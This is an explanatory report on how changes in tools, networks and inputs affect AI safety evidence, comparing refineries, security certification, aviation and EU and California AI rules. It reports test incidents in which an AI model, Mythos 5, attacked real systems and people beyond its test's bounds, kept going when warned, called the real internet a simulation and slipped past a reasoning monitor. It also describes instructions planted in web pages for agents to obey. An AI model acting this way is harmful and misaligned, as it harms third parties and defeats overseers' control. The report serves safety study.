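Neither case shows whether open internet access made the agents behave worse. That would take matched runs with the connection open and closed, and all of AISI's runs had internet access. The results do show that the model matters, since nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs went out of bounds, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 runs of the other five models.

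Anthropic's numbers are even harder to use. Anthropic selected the 141,006 runs only because the models might have had access to an open network, so dividing six by 141,006 does not give the rate at which models misbehave on one. Anthropic also warns that its three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

An agent without a connection cannot reach a real system, so researchers comparing the two conditions would have to count attempted attacks instead of real systems attacked. They would also have to separate the effect of the connection from the effect of what the agent is told about it, since Anthropic thinks its models might have acted differently if the prompt had said they had internet access.

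The most useful experiments so far are replays, in which researchers restart a model from a point in a recorded run, sometimes after editing the text it sees. When Anthropic edited the recorded run involving the harmful software package to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 still went ahead in most versions and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Opus 4.7 responded much more strongly to hints that nobody had authorized the attack. An internal research model had stopped on its own in July after realizing that its target was real, but it carried on in most replays, so the original run had made it look safer than it was.

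In October, Anthropic and AISI each published experiments based on AISI's incident, and their results differ. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's researchers replayed the run from just before the attack, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time. A warning in its notes that real people could be harmed reduced this to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped in only 2% of replays, or 5% if the researchers added explicit proof that it was dealing with real developers. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, adds that three other models attacked in 0% to 13% of replays from the same point.

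AISI also edited a summary of the model's progress to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. According to *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* in The Indian Express, this did not lower the rate of attacks. The difference may come from what the edits said, or from how far the model had already gone. If timing is the reason, an agent that learns about a change in its surroundings halfway through a task may react differently from one that knows from the start.

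All these experiments change only what the model reads about its surroundings. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that, in AISI's simulated replications, Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it agreed, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It also often justified itself with poor arguments that the people were simulated. That conclusion is correct in a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about applying its own simulated results to the real world. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even if the model says it thinks the setting is simulated. That seems safer, since Mythos 5 also described the real internet as a simulation.

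The experiments are also weak evidence about ordinary use, where the classifiers are normally on. Anthropic checked its safeguards against its own recordings and found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a model it sells more widely, would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July. But another monitor, which reads the model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to treat the setting as simulated.

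Both organizations have since restricted internet access in their tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber testing, and AISI (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm no matter how a model behaves. Restricting access makes testing safer, but it may make the tests less like real use, in which many agents have internet access all day.

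### Four systems in one hospital

An AI system's surroundings can also change when a nearby system is updated. The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a research organization whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives an invented example in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). In the example, a hospital uses four AI systems from different suppliers, and each works acceptably on its own.

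- **System A** estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications within 30 days of an operation.
- **System B** suggests how much anesthetic to give during the operation, and is more cautious if A has rated the patient high-risk.
- **System C** monitors patients on the ward afterwards and alerts staff if their vital signs get worse. It uses tighter alert thresholds for patients A has rated high-risk and looser ones for low-risk patients, so that staff don't get too many alarms.
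- **System D** helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly based on C's estimate of how likely a patient is to deteriorate.

A's supplier then releases a routine update, which recalibrates the model on a larger and more recent group of patients and makes its scores more accurate for elderly people. The supplier had described this kind of update in advance, so CERRE thinks EU law would probably not treat it as a substantial modification. But a given score now means something slightly different. B and C may be receiving inputs outside the range on which their suppliers validated them, and C may perform worse although nobody has changed it.

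CERRE gives no figures, but invented ones show how this could happen. Suppose that 50 of the hospital's next 1,000 patients deteriorate after surgery. Ten of the 50 are elderly people whom the old A would have rated high-risk and the new A rates low-risk. The share of deteriorating patients that C misses is

$$R = \sum_x P(x)\, e(x)$$

Here *x* is a kind of patient, defined partly by A's rating. *P*(*x*) is the share of deteriorating patients who are of that kind, and *e*(*x*) is the chance that C misses one of them. Suppose C misses 10% of patients when it uses the thresholds that suit them, but 40% of these elderly patients when it uses its looser thresholds. The looser thresholds were set using patients whom the old A rated low-risk, most of them younger.

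| | Other 40 patients | 10 re-rated patients | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before A's update | 4 missed | 1 missed | 10% |
| After A's update | 4 missed | 4 missed | 16% |

*e*(*x*) is the same before and after the update because C is the same program. The update changed *P*(*x*) by creating a group of elderly patients with low-risk ratings. Such patients were rare or absent when C's supplier tested C.

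B might also be less cautious with the same ten patients during the operation, and D might free up a bed too early because C's estimate reached it too late or was too low. A single update to A could therefore weaken several protections for the same people. CERRE describes this as the risk that errors spread and grow when systems feed into one another.

The suppliers might not notice. A's tests would show an improvement, and C's supplier would have no reason to run new tests, since it hadn't changed anything. Staff on the ward would get fewer alarms and might be pleased.

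C could also get better, though CERRE says only that its performance may decline. If the old A had rated too many elderly patients high-risk, the update might remove mostly false alarms, and staff might respond faster to the rest. Testing this would be much easier than in the cyber cases, because the hospital could run past patients' records through C twice, once with A's old scores and once with the new ones, without putting anyone at risk. The result would be imperfect, since some of those patients got better because staff responded to the original alarms. Only the hospital uses all four systems together in the example, so it is in the best position to run this test, but it would first have to know that A had changed.

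## How do other safety-critical fields treat changes in inputs and surroundings?

The hospital's problem is older than AI. Refineries, security-chip makers, airlines and driverless-car developers all use systems that are approved under one set of conditions and later have to work under others. Engineers and regulators in these fields have had to settle what counts as a change, who must notice it and what to redo afterwards.

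| Field | What counts as a change | Who has to notice | What has to be redone |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chemical plants and refineries | New chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, unless the replacement meets the design specification | The company that runs the plant | A review before the change, and a fresh look at the hazards every five years |
| Certified security products | A change to the product or to how its maker develops it and, in newer rules, new kinds of attack | The maker for its own changes, and often outside researchers for attacks | An impact analysis or a partial new evaluation |
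| Validated encryption software | Any change to the code, and in part a move to an untested operating system | The vendor | New tests, or only a statement by the vendor |
| US aircraft | Anything that makes a type of aircraft unsafe, even new equipment on the ground | The manufacturer and the regulator | Limits on flying first, then tests and repairs |
| Driverless cars | Roads or weather outside the declared conditions, and changes on the roads inside them | The developer | The parts of the safety case that the change affects |

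The fields differ most on cases in which the approved system itself stays the same.

### What US chemical plants must review

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator of workplace safety, issued its main rule on chemical disasters in 1992. OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* applies to sites with large amounts of toxic, explosive or flammable material, including oil refineries. Its clause on management of change, 29 CFR 1910.119(l), covers changes to "process chemicals, technology, equipment, and procedures". Before making one, the company has to work out:

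- the technical basis for the change
- its effect on safety and health
- how the operating procedures need to change
- how long the change will last
- who has to authorize it

The company must also train the affected workers before it restarts the process, and update any written safety information that the change has made out of date.

The clause exempts a "replacement in kind", which is any replacement that satisfies the design specification. A company can replace a worn pump with an identical one without a review. But OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* gives replacing a steel valve with a brass one as an example of a subtle change that the company needs to evaluate.

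Plants need some exemption like this. *Replacement in Kind* (2020), a guideline from the insurer AXA XL, explains that maintenance goes on all the time in a large facility, so a review system that had to handle every job would soon break down. It describes a replacement in kind as one that meets the original design specification "and so does not change the hazards in kind or degree". The exemption relies on that inference, so a replacement that met the specification but increased the danger would go through without review.

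The clause does not clearly cover changes in feedstock, the raw material that a plant processes. It never uses the word, although crude oil is a "process chemical" on any natural reading. OSHA's training handout *Examples of Changes that Should Be Considered for Inclusion in the Scope* lists raw materials among the changes a company should consider covering. Other parts of the rule require quality control for raw materials and safe upper and lower limits for such things as temperature and composition. But if a refinery buys a crude oil with more sulfur than before, though still below the limit, a manager could argue that it satisfies the design specification and needs no review, and nothing in the clause clearly rules this out.

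The rule also guards against unreported changes. At least every five years, a team must update and revalidate the hazard analysis, the study of what could go wrong in the process, so that it matches the current process.

### Rising sulfur at Richmond

On August 6, 2012, a pipe burst at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's final report, *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015), describes how a cloud of hot oil vapor engulfed 19 employees. Eighteen got out before the cloud caught fire about two minutes later, and the other, a firefighter, walked out through the flames in his protective suit. Six employees had minor injuries. In the following weeks, about 15,000 people from nearby towns sought treatment for breathing problems, sore throats and other complaints, and hospitals admitted about 20 of them.

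The pipe carried light gas oil from the column that separates crude oil into its components. Sulfur compounds in hot oil react with steel and thin it evenly over a wide area, a process called sulfidation corrosion. A pipe that thins this way tends to burst instead of springing a small leak.

In 1984, most of the crude at Chevron's Richmond refinery came from Alaska's North Slope and contained about 1% sulfur. The refinery then bought more foreign crude. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Interim Investigation Report* (2013) found that the sulfur content of the refinery's crude rose by nearly 85% between 1984 and 2012, including a 32% rise from 1998 to 1999. The blend never exceeded the unit's design limit for sulfur.

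Chevron carried out management-of-change reviews when it introduced a new crude, but they dealt with general operating matters and did not analyze sulfidation corrosion. Chevron did not review the rising sulfur itself or adjust its corrosion monitoring. The original design included equipment that removed hydrogen sulfide, the most aggressive of the sulfur compounds, from this stream, which is why the designers could use ordinary carbon steel. Chevron took that equipment out of service in 1991, also without a review.

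The section of pipe that burst was 52 inches long, and its wall was originally 0.322 inches thick. The Board's figures show how its wear accelerated. The last column is calculated by division.

| Period | Share of original wall lost | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 to 2002 | about 33% | 1.3% |
| 2002 to 2012 | about 57% | 5.7% |

Engineers plan replacements by estimating how long a pipe will last:

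$$\text{remaining life} = \frac{\text{thickness now} - \text{minimum thickness}}{\text{loss per year}}$$

In 2002 the pipe's wall was about 0.216 inches thick, and the refinery scrapped pipes once their walls thinned to 0.14 inches. The pipe would have lasted about 18 more years if it had kept losing metal at its average rate between 1976 and 2002. It had only about four years left at the rate it lost metal after 2002. Both estimates use the same calculation, but the first rate comes from years when the oil contained less sulfur.

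The sulfur was only one cause. The oil leaving the column also became hotter, from 625 °F in 1992 to 680 °F in 2002. The failed section contained only 0.01% silicon, and carbon steel with little silicon can corrode up to 16 times faster than steel with more. The elbow next to it, with 0.16% silicon, had thinned much less. The Board concludes that the extra sulfur likely increased corrosion but does not estimate how much of the damage it caused. A change in input can destroy one weak part that nobody has identified while leaving most of the system unharmed.

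In 2002 a Chevron inspector found the thinning and recommended better steel. According to a written recommendation, the piping would reach scrapping thickness in four years and was running about 100 °F above the temperature limit for carbon steel in that service. Managers praised the inspector's work as "a save". During the 2007 shutdown they replaced the piping downstream of the pumps but left the thinned section, because limited inspection data suggested it would last until 2011. No one measured that section again. The Board counts at least six recommendations over ten years to inspect more of the line or upgrade it.

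The five-year safeguard failed as well. When Chevron analyzed the unit's hazards in 2009, the team had no corrosion specialist and did not list corrosion as a possible cause of a leak in this pipe. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary* (2017) explains that Chevron's teams identified mechanisms like sulfidation only if a participant happened to know about them. The Board therefore urged Chevron to add a separate review of the ways equipment can deteriorate, and accepted Chevron's response in March 2017. Greg Karras, a scientist at the campaign group Communities for a Better Environment, urged regulators to go further and require careful analysis before approving any change in feedstock, according to East Bay Express' *Chevron Management Failures Led to Massive August 2012 Explosion in Richmond*.

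Under API 570, an industry standard for inspecting pipes, companies should review changes in the process as well as in the hardware. The Board found that Chevron had not complied with it. California's workplace regulator issued citations after the fire, but none for failing to review the sulfur. It did fault Chevron for overlooking possible hazards from units upstream and downstream, which is the gap described in CERRE's hospital example.

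### A certified product that stays the same while attacks improve

Common Criteria is an international standard for testing the security of products such as passport chips and firewalls. A laboratory checks the product against a written list of security claims, a government-backed body issues a certificate, and the countries in a recognition arrangement accept one another's certificates. The certificate applies to one version of the product, called the target of evaluation.

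Assurance continuity is the set of procedures for keeping a certificate meaningful after something changes. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Assurance Continuity* (2024), guidance for smart cards, defines two procedures, maintenance and re-evaluation. Maintenance confirms that a change to the product, or to how its maker develops it, has not reduced the assurance, and the developer supports this with an impact analysis report. If the changes are serious enough to require a new baseline, independent evaluators re-evaluate the product, reusing old results where they can.

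Common Criteria's *Assurance Continuity* (2012) covered only two procedures, maintenance and re-evaluation, and both start with a change made by the developer. Suppose a bank card's chip passed its tests in 2020, and in 2025 researchers find a cheap way to extract its secret key with a laser. The chip is the same, but a thief can now do what the laboratory could not. The 2012 document had no category for this case. *Assurance Continuity* (2021) also covers a third procedure, re-assessment.

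Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which runs that country's scheme, describes the new re-assessment procedure in *JISEC-Assurance Continuity*. It applies when the certified product has not changed but the attacks against it have. The European Union's certification rules, in a copy published by Lexaris, likewise list a re-assessment of whether "an unchanged certified ICT product still meets its security requirements". Most of the original paperwork remains valid because the design is the same, and evaluators mainly have to repeat the search for exploitable weaknesses.

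National practice is still uneven. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Assurance Continuity* (2025) lists re-evaluation and maintenance as the two available routes, although it builds on the international requirements of February 2024. Having a re-assessment procedure also does not ensure that anyone requests a re-assessment. *The new paradigm of security certification* (2020), by the smart-card industry association Eurosmart, notes that certificates under the older European arrangement showed only that a product met its requirements when it was certified. Eurosmart expected the EU's new scheme to improve how authorities monitor products after certification.

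### Encryption software on an untested computer

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data and generate keys. Federal agencies must use validated modules to protect sensitive information. Each validation certificate for a software module names the operating systems and hardware on which a laboratory tested it.

Vendors often want to run the same module on a newer operating system. The program's guidance allows this if the vendor does not have to alter the module's code, and the vendor itself can affirm that the module works there. The module keeps its certificate, but unless the certificate lists the new environment, the program makes no statement about whether the module works correctly there or how strong its keys are.

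The strength of cryptographic keys is a good reason for this caution. A module creates keys from random numbers, which it gets by collecting unpredictable events from its surroundings, such as the exact timing of hardware signals. A desktop computer may supply plenty of these, but a small device that has just been switched on may supply very few, and two copies of the same virtual machine may start from identical states. The same code could then produce keys that an attacker can guess, with no error message, just as the invented $5,000 refund raised no error.

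The FIPS rule is more precise than the process-safety clause about who vouches for what. A buyer can see from the certificate whether a laboratory tested the exact combination or only the vendor says it works. The weakness is that the vendor has a commercial interest in claiming that it works. An agency that accepts the vendor's affirmation has to judge the risk itself.

### New transmitters near airports

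A radio altimeter bounces a signal off the ground to measure an aircraft's height. Pilots and automatic systems depend on it in the last moments before landing, especially in fog. Altimeters use frequencies between 4.2 and 4.4 gigahertz, and for decades the neighboring frequencies carried only weak signals. In early 2021 the US communications regulator finished auctioning the band from 3.7 to 3.98 gigahertz to mobile phone companies for 5G service, which uses much stronger transmitters. RTCA, an aviation standards body, had warned in October 2020 that 5G signals in this band could interfere with altimeters.

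The altimeters had not changed and still met the standards under which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved them. On December 7, 2021, the FAA nevertheless issued two airworthiness directives, which are binding orders to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft. The directives, one for airplanes and one for helicopters, barred certain operations that depend on the altimeter, such as automatic landings in poor visibility, wherever the agency issued a notice that 5G signals might interfere.

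AT&T and Verizon twice postponed the launch of their new service, from December 5, 2021, to January 19, 2022, and agreed to limit transmissions around some airports. Meanwhile, the FAA compared particular altimeter models with the transmitters near particular runways. Just before the launch, it cleared an estimated 45% of the US commercial fleet for low-visibility landings at many of the affected airports, and by the end of January it had cleared about 90%. A later directive required airliners to have interference-tolerant altimeters by February 2024, and airlines fitted filters or replaced units.

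Interference with the altimeter could also affect other equipment. In January 2022 the FAA issued a separate directive for the Boeing 787, because a false altitude reading might prevent its engines and brakes from switching to landing mode. Airlines had to revise their landing-distance calculations for airports with possible interference, and could not send a 787 there if certain braking-related equipment was out of order.

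The wireless industry objected that nearly 40 countries already used similar frequencies for 5G without a confirmed case of harm to aircraft. The FAA answered that American transmitters could be more powerful and closer to runways. Both claims could be true, and at the time neither side had test results for every altimeter against every transmitter. Without that evidence, the FAA restricted flights first and lifted the restrictions as test results arrived, burdening airlines that had changed nothing themselves.

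To decide which runways were safe, the FAA needed the location and power of the transmitters, which only the phone companies had. The auction also gave everyone many months of warning, whereas few website owners would think to warn the operators of AI agents before editing a page.

### The conditions a driverless car is built for

Developers of automated cars declare an operational design domain, a term from the engineering society SAE International for the conditions in which a system is designed to work. These can include places, road types, speeds, weather and time of day. One service might be limited to dry roads in one city at up to 45 miles an hour. The domain is an example of an operating envelope, the declared range of inputs, tools and surroundings within which a developer claims the safety evidence holds.

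A self-driving car can meet unfamiliar conditions in two ways. It may leave its domain, the declared set of conditions it is designed to handle, for example when snow starts to fall. It then has to notice this and stop safely or hand over control. Its surroundings may also change within the domain. A city might paint its bus lanes a new color, or electric scooters might appear on streets that had none when engineers collected their test data. The weather, road type and speed limit would still match the declared conditions, so checking them would not reveal the change.

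UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case but does not prescribe particular tests or pass marks. The developer has to define the vehicle's operating domain, argue that the vehicle stays acceptably safe when it leaves that domain, and plan for changes in the domain after launch. The developer also has to monitor the vehicles for evidence that contradicts the safety case, partly through safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case.

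Suppose the claim is that the car detects people on scooters in time to brake, and the indicator is the number of late detections per million miles. If scooters become common and the number crosses its threshold, the claim no longer holds, even though nobody has changed the car. The developer then has to repair that part of the argument, perhaps by adding training data or keeping the cars off certain streets.

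The indicator works only if somebody thought of the right claim beforehand. Chevron measured the thickness of its pipes, but mostly at elbows, which contained more silicon and wore more slowly than the straight section that failed. UL 4600 is also voluntary unless a regulator or contract makes it binding. A developer who writes a weak safety case may also choose weak indicators.

### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

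The main problem with relying on old evidence is familiar in the oil industry. A recommended practice on sulfidation corrosion, quoted by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, explains that a refinery that consistently processed one crude could often predict its corrosion from experience, while such predictions may be inaccurate or even impossible for one that processes tens of crudes a year. Similarly, an agent's past test results may not predict its behavior when its tool versions and document collections change often.

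Richmond's reviews also resemble the checks that agent developers run. Each new crude triggered a review of general operations, much as each release of Qwen Code had to pass automated tests of whether the code ran. Neither check covered what was getting worse. There was also no obvious moment to review a gradual rise in sulfur, just as there is none for a policy collection that grows by a few documents a week.

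In some ways agents are easier to manage than pipes. Corrosion from crude oil is permanent, so going back to the old crude in 2003 would not have restored the pipe wall. An agent's weights do not wear out, so if an operator restores the old tools, documents and harness, the agent should behave about as it did before, apart from the effects of its stored notes and past actions. Developers can also test a copy of an agent on the new inputs before customers use it, whereas a refiner cannot run a spare refinery for ten years to see which pipe thins first.

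An AI agent's tools and surroundings can change much faster than the inputs and surroundings in these other fields. OSHA requires a new hazard review every five years, and the FAA had weeks to deal with one change that affected a limited number of altimeter models and airports. Some harnesses have several releases a week, and the pages an agent can open have no fixed list of owners or versions.

The larger difference is what people can learn about an input before they use it. A refinery can measure the sulfur, acidity and density of its crude in a laboratory. Engineers know that more sulfur and more heat speed up corrosion, so they can tell from a sulfur reading at least whether the risk has risen or fallen. Chevron could obtain such numbers but did too little with them. No comparable number exists for a web page or a tool description. Nawal and colleagues found that even a page that warns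 against a harmful act can make a model more likely to help with it.

Unlike crude oil, text can carry instructions. If a stranger adds a sentence to a courier's tracking page telling any AI system that reads it to approve the refund, the agent may obey. Security certification is the closest parallel, since it deals with opponents who adapt, but its evaluators can usually specify which inputs a product should treat as commands and test whether anything else gets through. A language model reads its operator's policy and the stranger's sentence in the same context, and nothing in the weights strictly separates the two. Filters can catch some planted instructions, but a filter for known phrasings may miss a new one. To assay a text fully, testers would have to predict what a particular model will do after reading it, and the most reliable way to find out is usually to have the model read it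 many times where its actions can do no harm.

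## Do AI laws and developers' safety frameworks count external changes?

Most AI rules require a company to do safety work before it releases a system or model, and specify which changes require it to repeat that work. Whether external changes count depends largely on whether the rule covers systems or models. A system includes its tools, prompts and data sources, so replacing one of these can change the system. A model consists mostly of its weights, which a new tool doesn't change.

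A shop's refund agent probably falls outside nearly all of these rules. They cover uses that legislators consider high-risk, such as hiring and medicine, or models powerful enough to contribute to a disaster. But if the same shop uses AI to screen job applicants, that use comes under the EU's rules for high-risk AI.

### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since 2024, sets its heaviest duties for high-risk AI systems. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider (usually the company that developed it) must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets requirements such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. Companies that use the system are called deployers. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, because EU legislators have postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, the National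 Law Review reported in July 2026.

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change to a system after its release that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Under Article 43(4), a system modified in this way needs a new conformity assessment. If another company made the modification, that company becomes the provider, with the provider's duties.

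This definition does not require new weights. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example. A new tool, prompt or document collection could therefore count if its effects were serious enough.

CERRE gives a hypothetical example in which a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then uses the system to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyzes video recordings of candidates. CERRE thinks these changes would probably amount to a substantial modification, because they give the system a new purpose, new data and new functions that nobody had assessed.

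Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might only extend the system to all the jobs it advertises. Or it might use the vendor's settings page to lower the shortlist cut-off and change the weight of each criterion. Different people would then get interviews, although the code and training data would not have changed.

It is also unclear whether a supplier's update counts as a change to the system. Suppose the hiring system sends each CV to an outside service that extracts the applicant's work history, and the service starts to leave out part-time jobs. Article 3(23) does not specify who has to make a change for it to count. If the service is part of the system, its update could be a substantial modification that neither the provider nor the retailer knows about, but if the system only consults the service, the system has not changed. The Act requires providers to document how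 a system interacts with outside software, which implies a boundary between the two, but it does not explain where to draw that boundary for an agent with dozens of tools.

Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the suppliers of its tools, services and components about the information and technical access it needs. A provider could use this agreement to require advance notice of updates. But the rule exempts tools that their makers offer to the public under a free and open-source license, unless they are general-purpose AI models, and many of the tools that agents use are offered this way. CERRE also points out that the Act gives little guidance on how companies should inform each other of modifications. It doesn't appear to require a company that modifies someone else's system to tell the original provider.

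Open-world changes fall outside the definition because they are not changes "to an AI system". If a job site redesigns its profile pages and the hiring system begins to misread them, the system itself has not changed. Other parts of the Act do apply. Article 15 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to faults in their environment. Article 72 requires providers to monitor a system's performance throughout its life and, where relevant, study how it interacts with other AI systems. A provider that discovers a breach of the requirements must correct it.

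Oddly, this means the redesign of the job site would not require a new assessment, but the provider's repair might, if it was large and unplanned. Similarly, the hospital whose ward monitor worsened after another supplier's update might not need a new assessment, because its four systems may not have been substantially modified.

### Changes that the provider planned for

A provider can keep a change outside the definition by planning for it in the first assessment. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release, and to its performance, do not count if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation.

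It is unclear whether this wording covers an agent that keeps notes. The agent's behavior changes with use, but its weights stay fixed, so in one sense it learns nothing. CERRE describes the provision as covering changes that result from user interactions or feedback from the surroundings, and an agent's memory seems to fit that description. The question might not matter, because the general exclusion in Article 3(23) applies to any foreseen change, whether or not the system learns.

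The exclusion makes the scope of the first assessment a strategic choice, as CERRE notes. Two providers of the same hiring system could describe it differently:

- One describes a system with a fixed list of tools and one set of documents. It has little to test at first, but each new tool or document might require a new assessment.
- The other describes a system that may use any tool of certain kinds and any document the employer uploads. It has far more to test at first, but can then change almost anything without starting again.

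The danger is that the second provider writes the broad description but runs only the first provider's tests. CERRE says later changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment, since anything beyond them could create new risks. This helps if the limits concern something measurable, such as the error rate for a group of applicants, but much less if the provider writes only that it "will update the document collection from time to time", because almost any update would fit that description.

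Many small changes can also add up to a large one, even if none would count alone. CERRE suggests that the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that will issue guidance on these rules, consider a periodic check of whether a series of minor updates has become a substantial modification. The check would resemble the hazard review done every five years at American chemical plants. CERRE offers this as an option and warns that it would add to companies' work.

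### What the Commission's guidelines could count

The Commission has promised guidelines on substantial modification. In June 2026, when CERRE wrote, they were still forthcoming, although the Commission had published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. CERRE proposes that the missing guidelines sort changes by the layer in which they occur:

| Layer | CERRE's examples |
|---|---|
| AI model | Training on different data, new human feedback, model distillation |
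| System | Added external tools, additional data sources, agent scaffolding, revised system prompts |
| Safeguards | Reconfigured input or output filters, replaced guardrails, changed safety thresholds |
| Organization | Changes to human oversight, or to who monitors the system after release |

The second row includes many of the operator-made changes described in earlier sections. Regulators who adopted it would accept that a company can alter a system's risks without changing the model. But the list includes system-level changes because they may "unlock new capabilities", and some harmful changes in experiments added no capabilities. In the train-ticket case, a more helpful tool description led the agent to search fewer stations. The articles that made Llama's answers more harmful also gave it no new function.

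CERRE's separate criteria would handle such cases better. The criteria are whether a change brings new functions with new risks, significantly affects how well the system performs its task, or significantly affects properties such as bias and robustness. Because these criteria concern a change's effects, someone would have to test the system after the change to apply them.

CERRE recommends three existing sources of advice for the Commission to draw on:

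- **The Blue Guide**, the Commission's general guide to product rules. It treats a product as new if someone changes its original performance, purpose or type in a way the first risk assessment did not foresee, the hazard has changed or the risk has risen, and the product is then made available again. Companies don't have to repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect.
- **Guidance on medical device software.** A group of European regulators has published examples of significant and insignificant software changes, together with a flowchart.
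- **Draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act**, the EU's law on the security of digital products. Its factors include whether an update introduces new ways to attack the product or makes a known risk more likely.

The last of these seems the most useful for agents. For example, an update that lets a hiring agent read applicants' personal websites gives strangers a new way to put instructions into its context. This update might count as a minor improvement in data collection on a list of software changes written for medical devices.

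All three still start from an update somebody makes to a product, so a web page that a stranger edits would not appear on any such list.

General-purpose assistants create another difficulty because they have no first assessment to compare with. Suppose a company gives all its employees a chat assistant and some of them use it to compare job candidates. No document describes the assistant's assessed purpose. If its developer then adds planning and tool use, the assistant could begin to take part in hiring decisions without anyone deciding to use it for hiring. CERRE considers the current rule on changes of purpose poorly suited to such cases because it is designed for companies that make a deliberate choice.

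CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the definition, so that companies are not afraid to improve their systems. Its research series received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in that reading, although the paper's author, Daniel Schnurr, takes full responsibility for its content. The argument still has some force, because Alibaba releases about ten versions of its coding harness in a week and nobody could repeat a conformity assessment that often.

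### General-purpose models in the EU

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which companies can adapt to many tasks. The strictest rules apply to models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The law presumes such risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* describes how developers can meet these duties. Developers sign it voluntarily, and it is not conclusive evidence that they comply. Working groups led by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and others wrote its chapter on safety and security, published in July 2025. Developers who sign it prepare a Model Report before release, which explains to the AI Office why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. Measure 7.6 obliges them to update the report if they have reasonable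 grounds to believe that this justification "has been materially undermined". It gives five kinds of example:

1. One of the conditions that the developer itself listed as invalidating its justification has come about.
2. The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially, for instance because the developer trained the model further, gave it more tools or let it use more computing power for each answer.
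3. The model's use, or its integration into AI systems, has changed materially.
4. A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
5. Developments have undermined the external validity of the tests, meaning how well they predict behavior outside the test environment, or have made the assessment inaccurate in some other way.

Affordances are roughly what a model's setup allows it to do. An appendix to the Code lists access to tools and physical systems as examples. The glossary treats copies of a model with different tools as different versions. A developer that gave an existing model access to a web browser would have to consider whether its report was still sound.

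The other examples cover changes the developer did not make. An update could become necessary if companies materially changed how they integrate the model into their products, or if changes in the world made the tests a poor guide to real use. For instance, a developer might have tested how well its model attacks computer networks without help from other agents. If public boards where agents share working methods then became common, the old results might understate the danger.

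If a developer's deliberate change to a model on the market makes an update necessary, the Code requires the developer to finish the new risk assessment and updated report before releasing the change. In other cases, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the reason for the update. Developers therefore get more time to respond to changes that other people make, although users may already be exposed to those changes.

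The Code requires developers to monitor their models after release and suggests methods such as collecting user feedback and watching software repositories and public forums. But a developer has to document how other companies build the model into their systems only "insofar as" it is aware of this. The duty also covers only systemic risks. If a supplier switched a shop's refund tool from cents to dollars, the shop could lose a lot of money, but no Model Report would change.

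Under Measure 7.2, a developer must also state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail. For a model tested without internet access, the obvious condition would be someone connecting it to the internet. The Code leaves the list to the developer, so a vague list would lead to few updates.

### The compute test for modifiers

The Commission uses a very different test to decide when a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one. Its guidelines of July 2025 tie this to a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and offer a rule of thumb based on computing power:

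$$\frac{C_{\text{modification}}}{C_{\text{original}}} > \frac{1}{3}$$

*C* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. If the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations, a company that modified it would become the provider only if the modification used more than 10^25. If the company can't be expected to know the original figure, the guidelines use a fixed threshold instead.

An external change involves no training, so its value is always zero. A company that gives a model new tools, a better harness and access to a live network scores zero, even if this makes the model far more dangerous, while a company that trains the model a little on its own customer emails scores slightly above zero.

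The two EU tests do not strictly contradict each other, because the compute test determines who has the provider's duties and Measure 7.6 determines when a provider's report is out of date. Together they leave the original developer responsible for reassessing a model after another company has changed its surroundings. The other company knows the new surroundings best, but it has no duty to write a Model Report. It may have duties as the provider of a high-risk system if its product is for a purpose such as hiring.

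### California's law on frontier models

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It covers frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

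The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides that a modification is big enough to require a new report. An external change might count under one developer's explanation but not another's.

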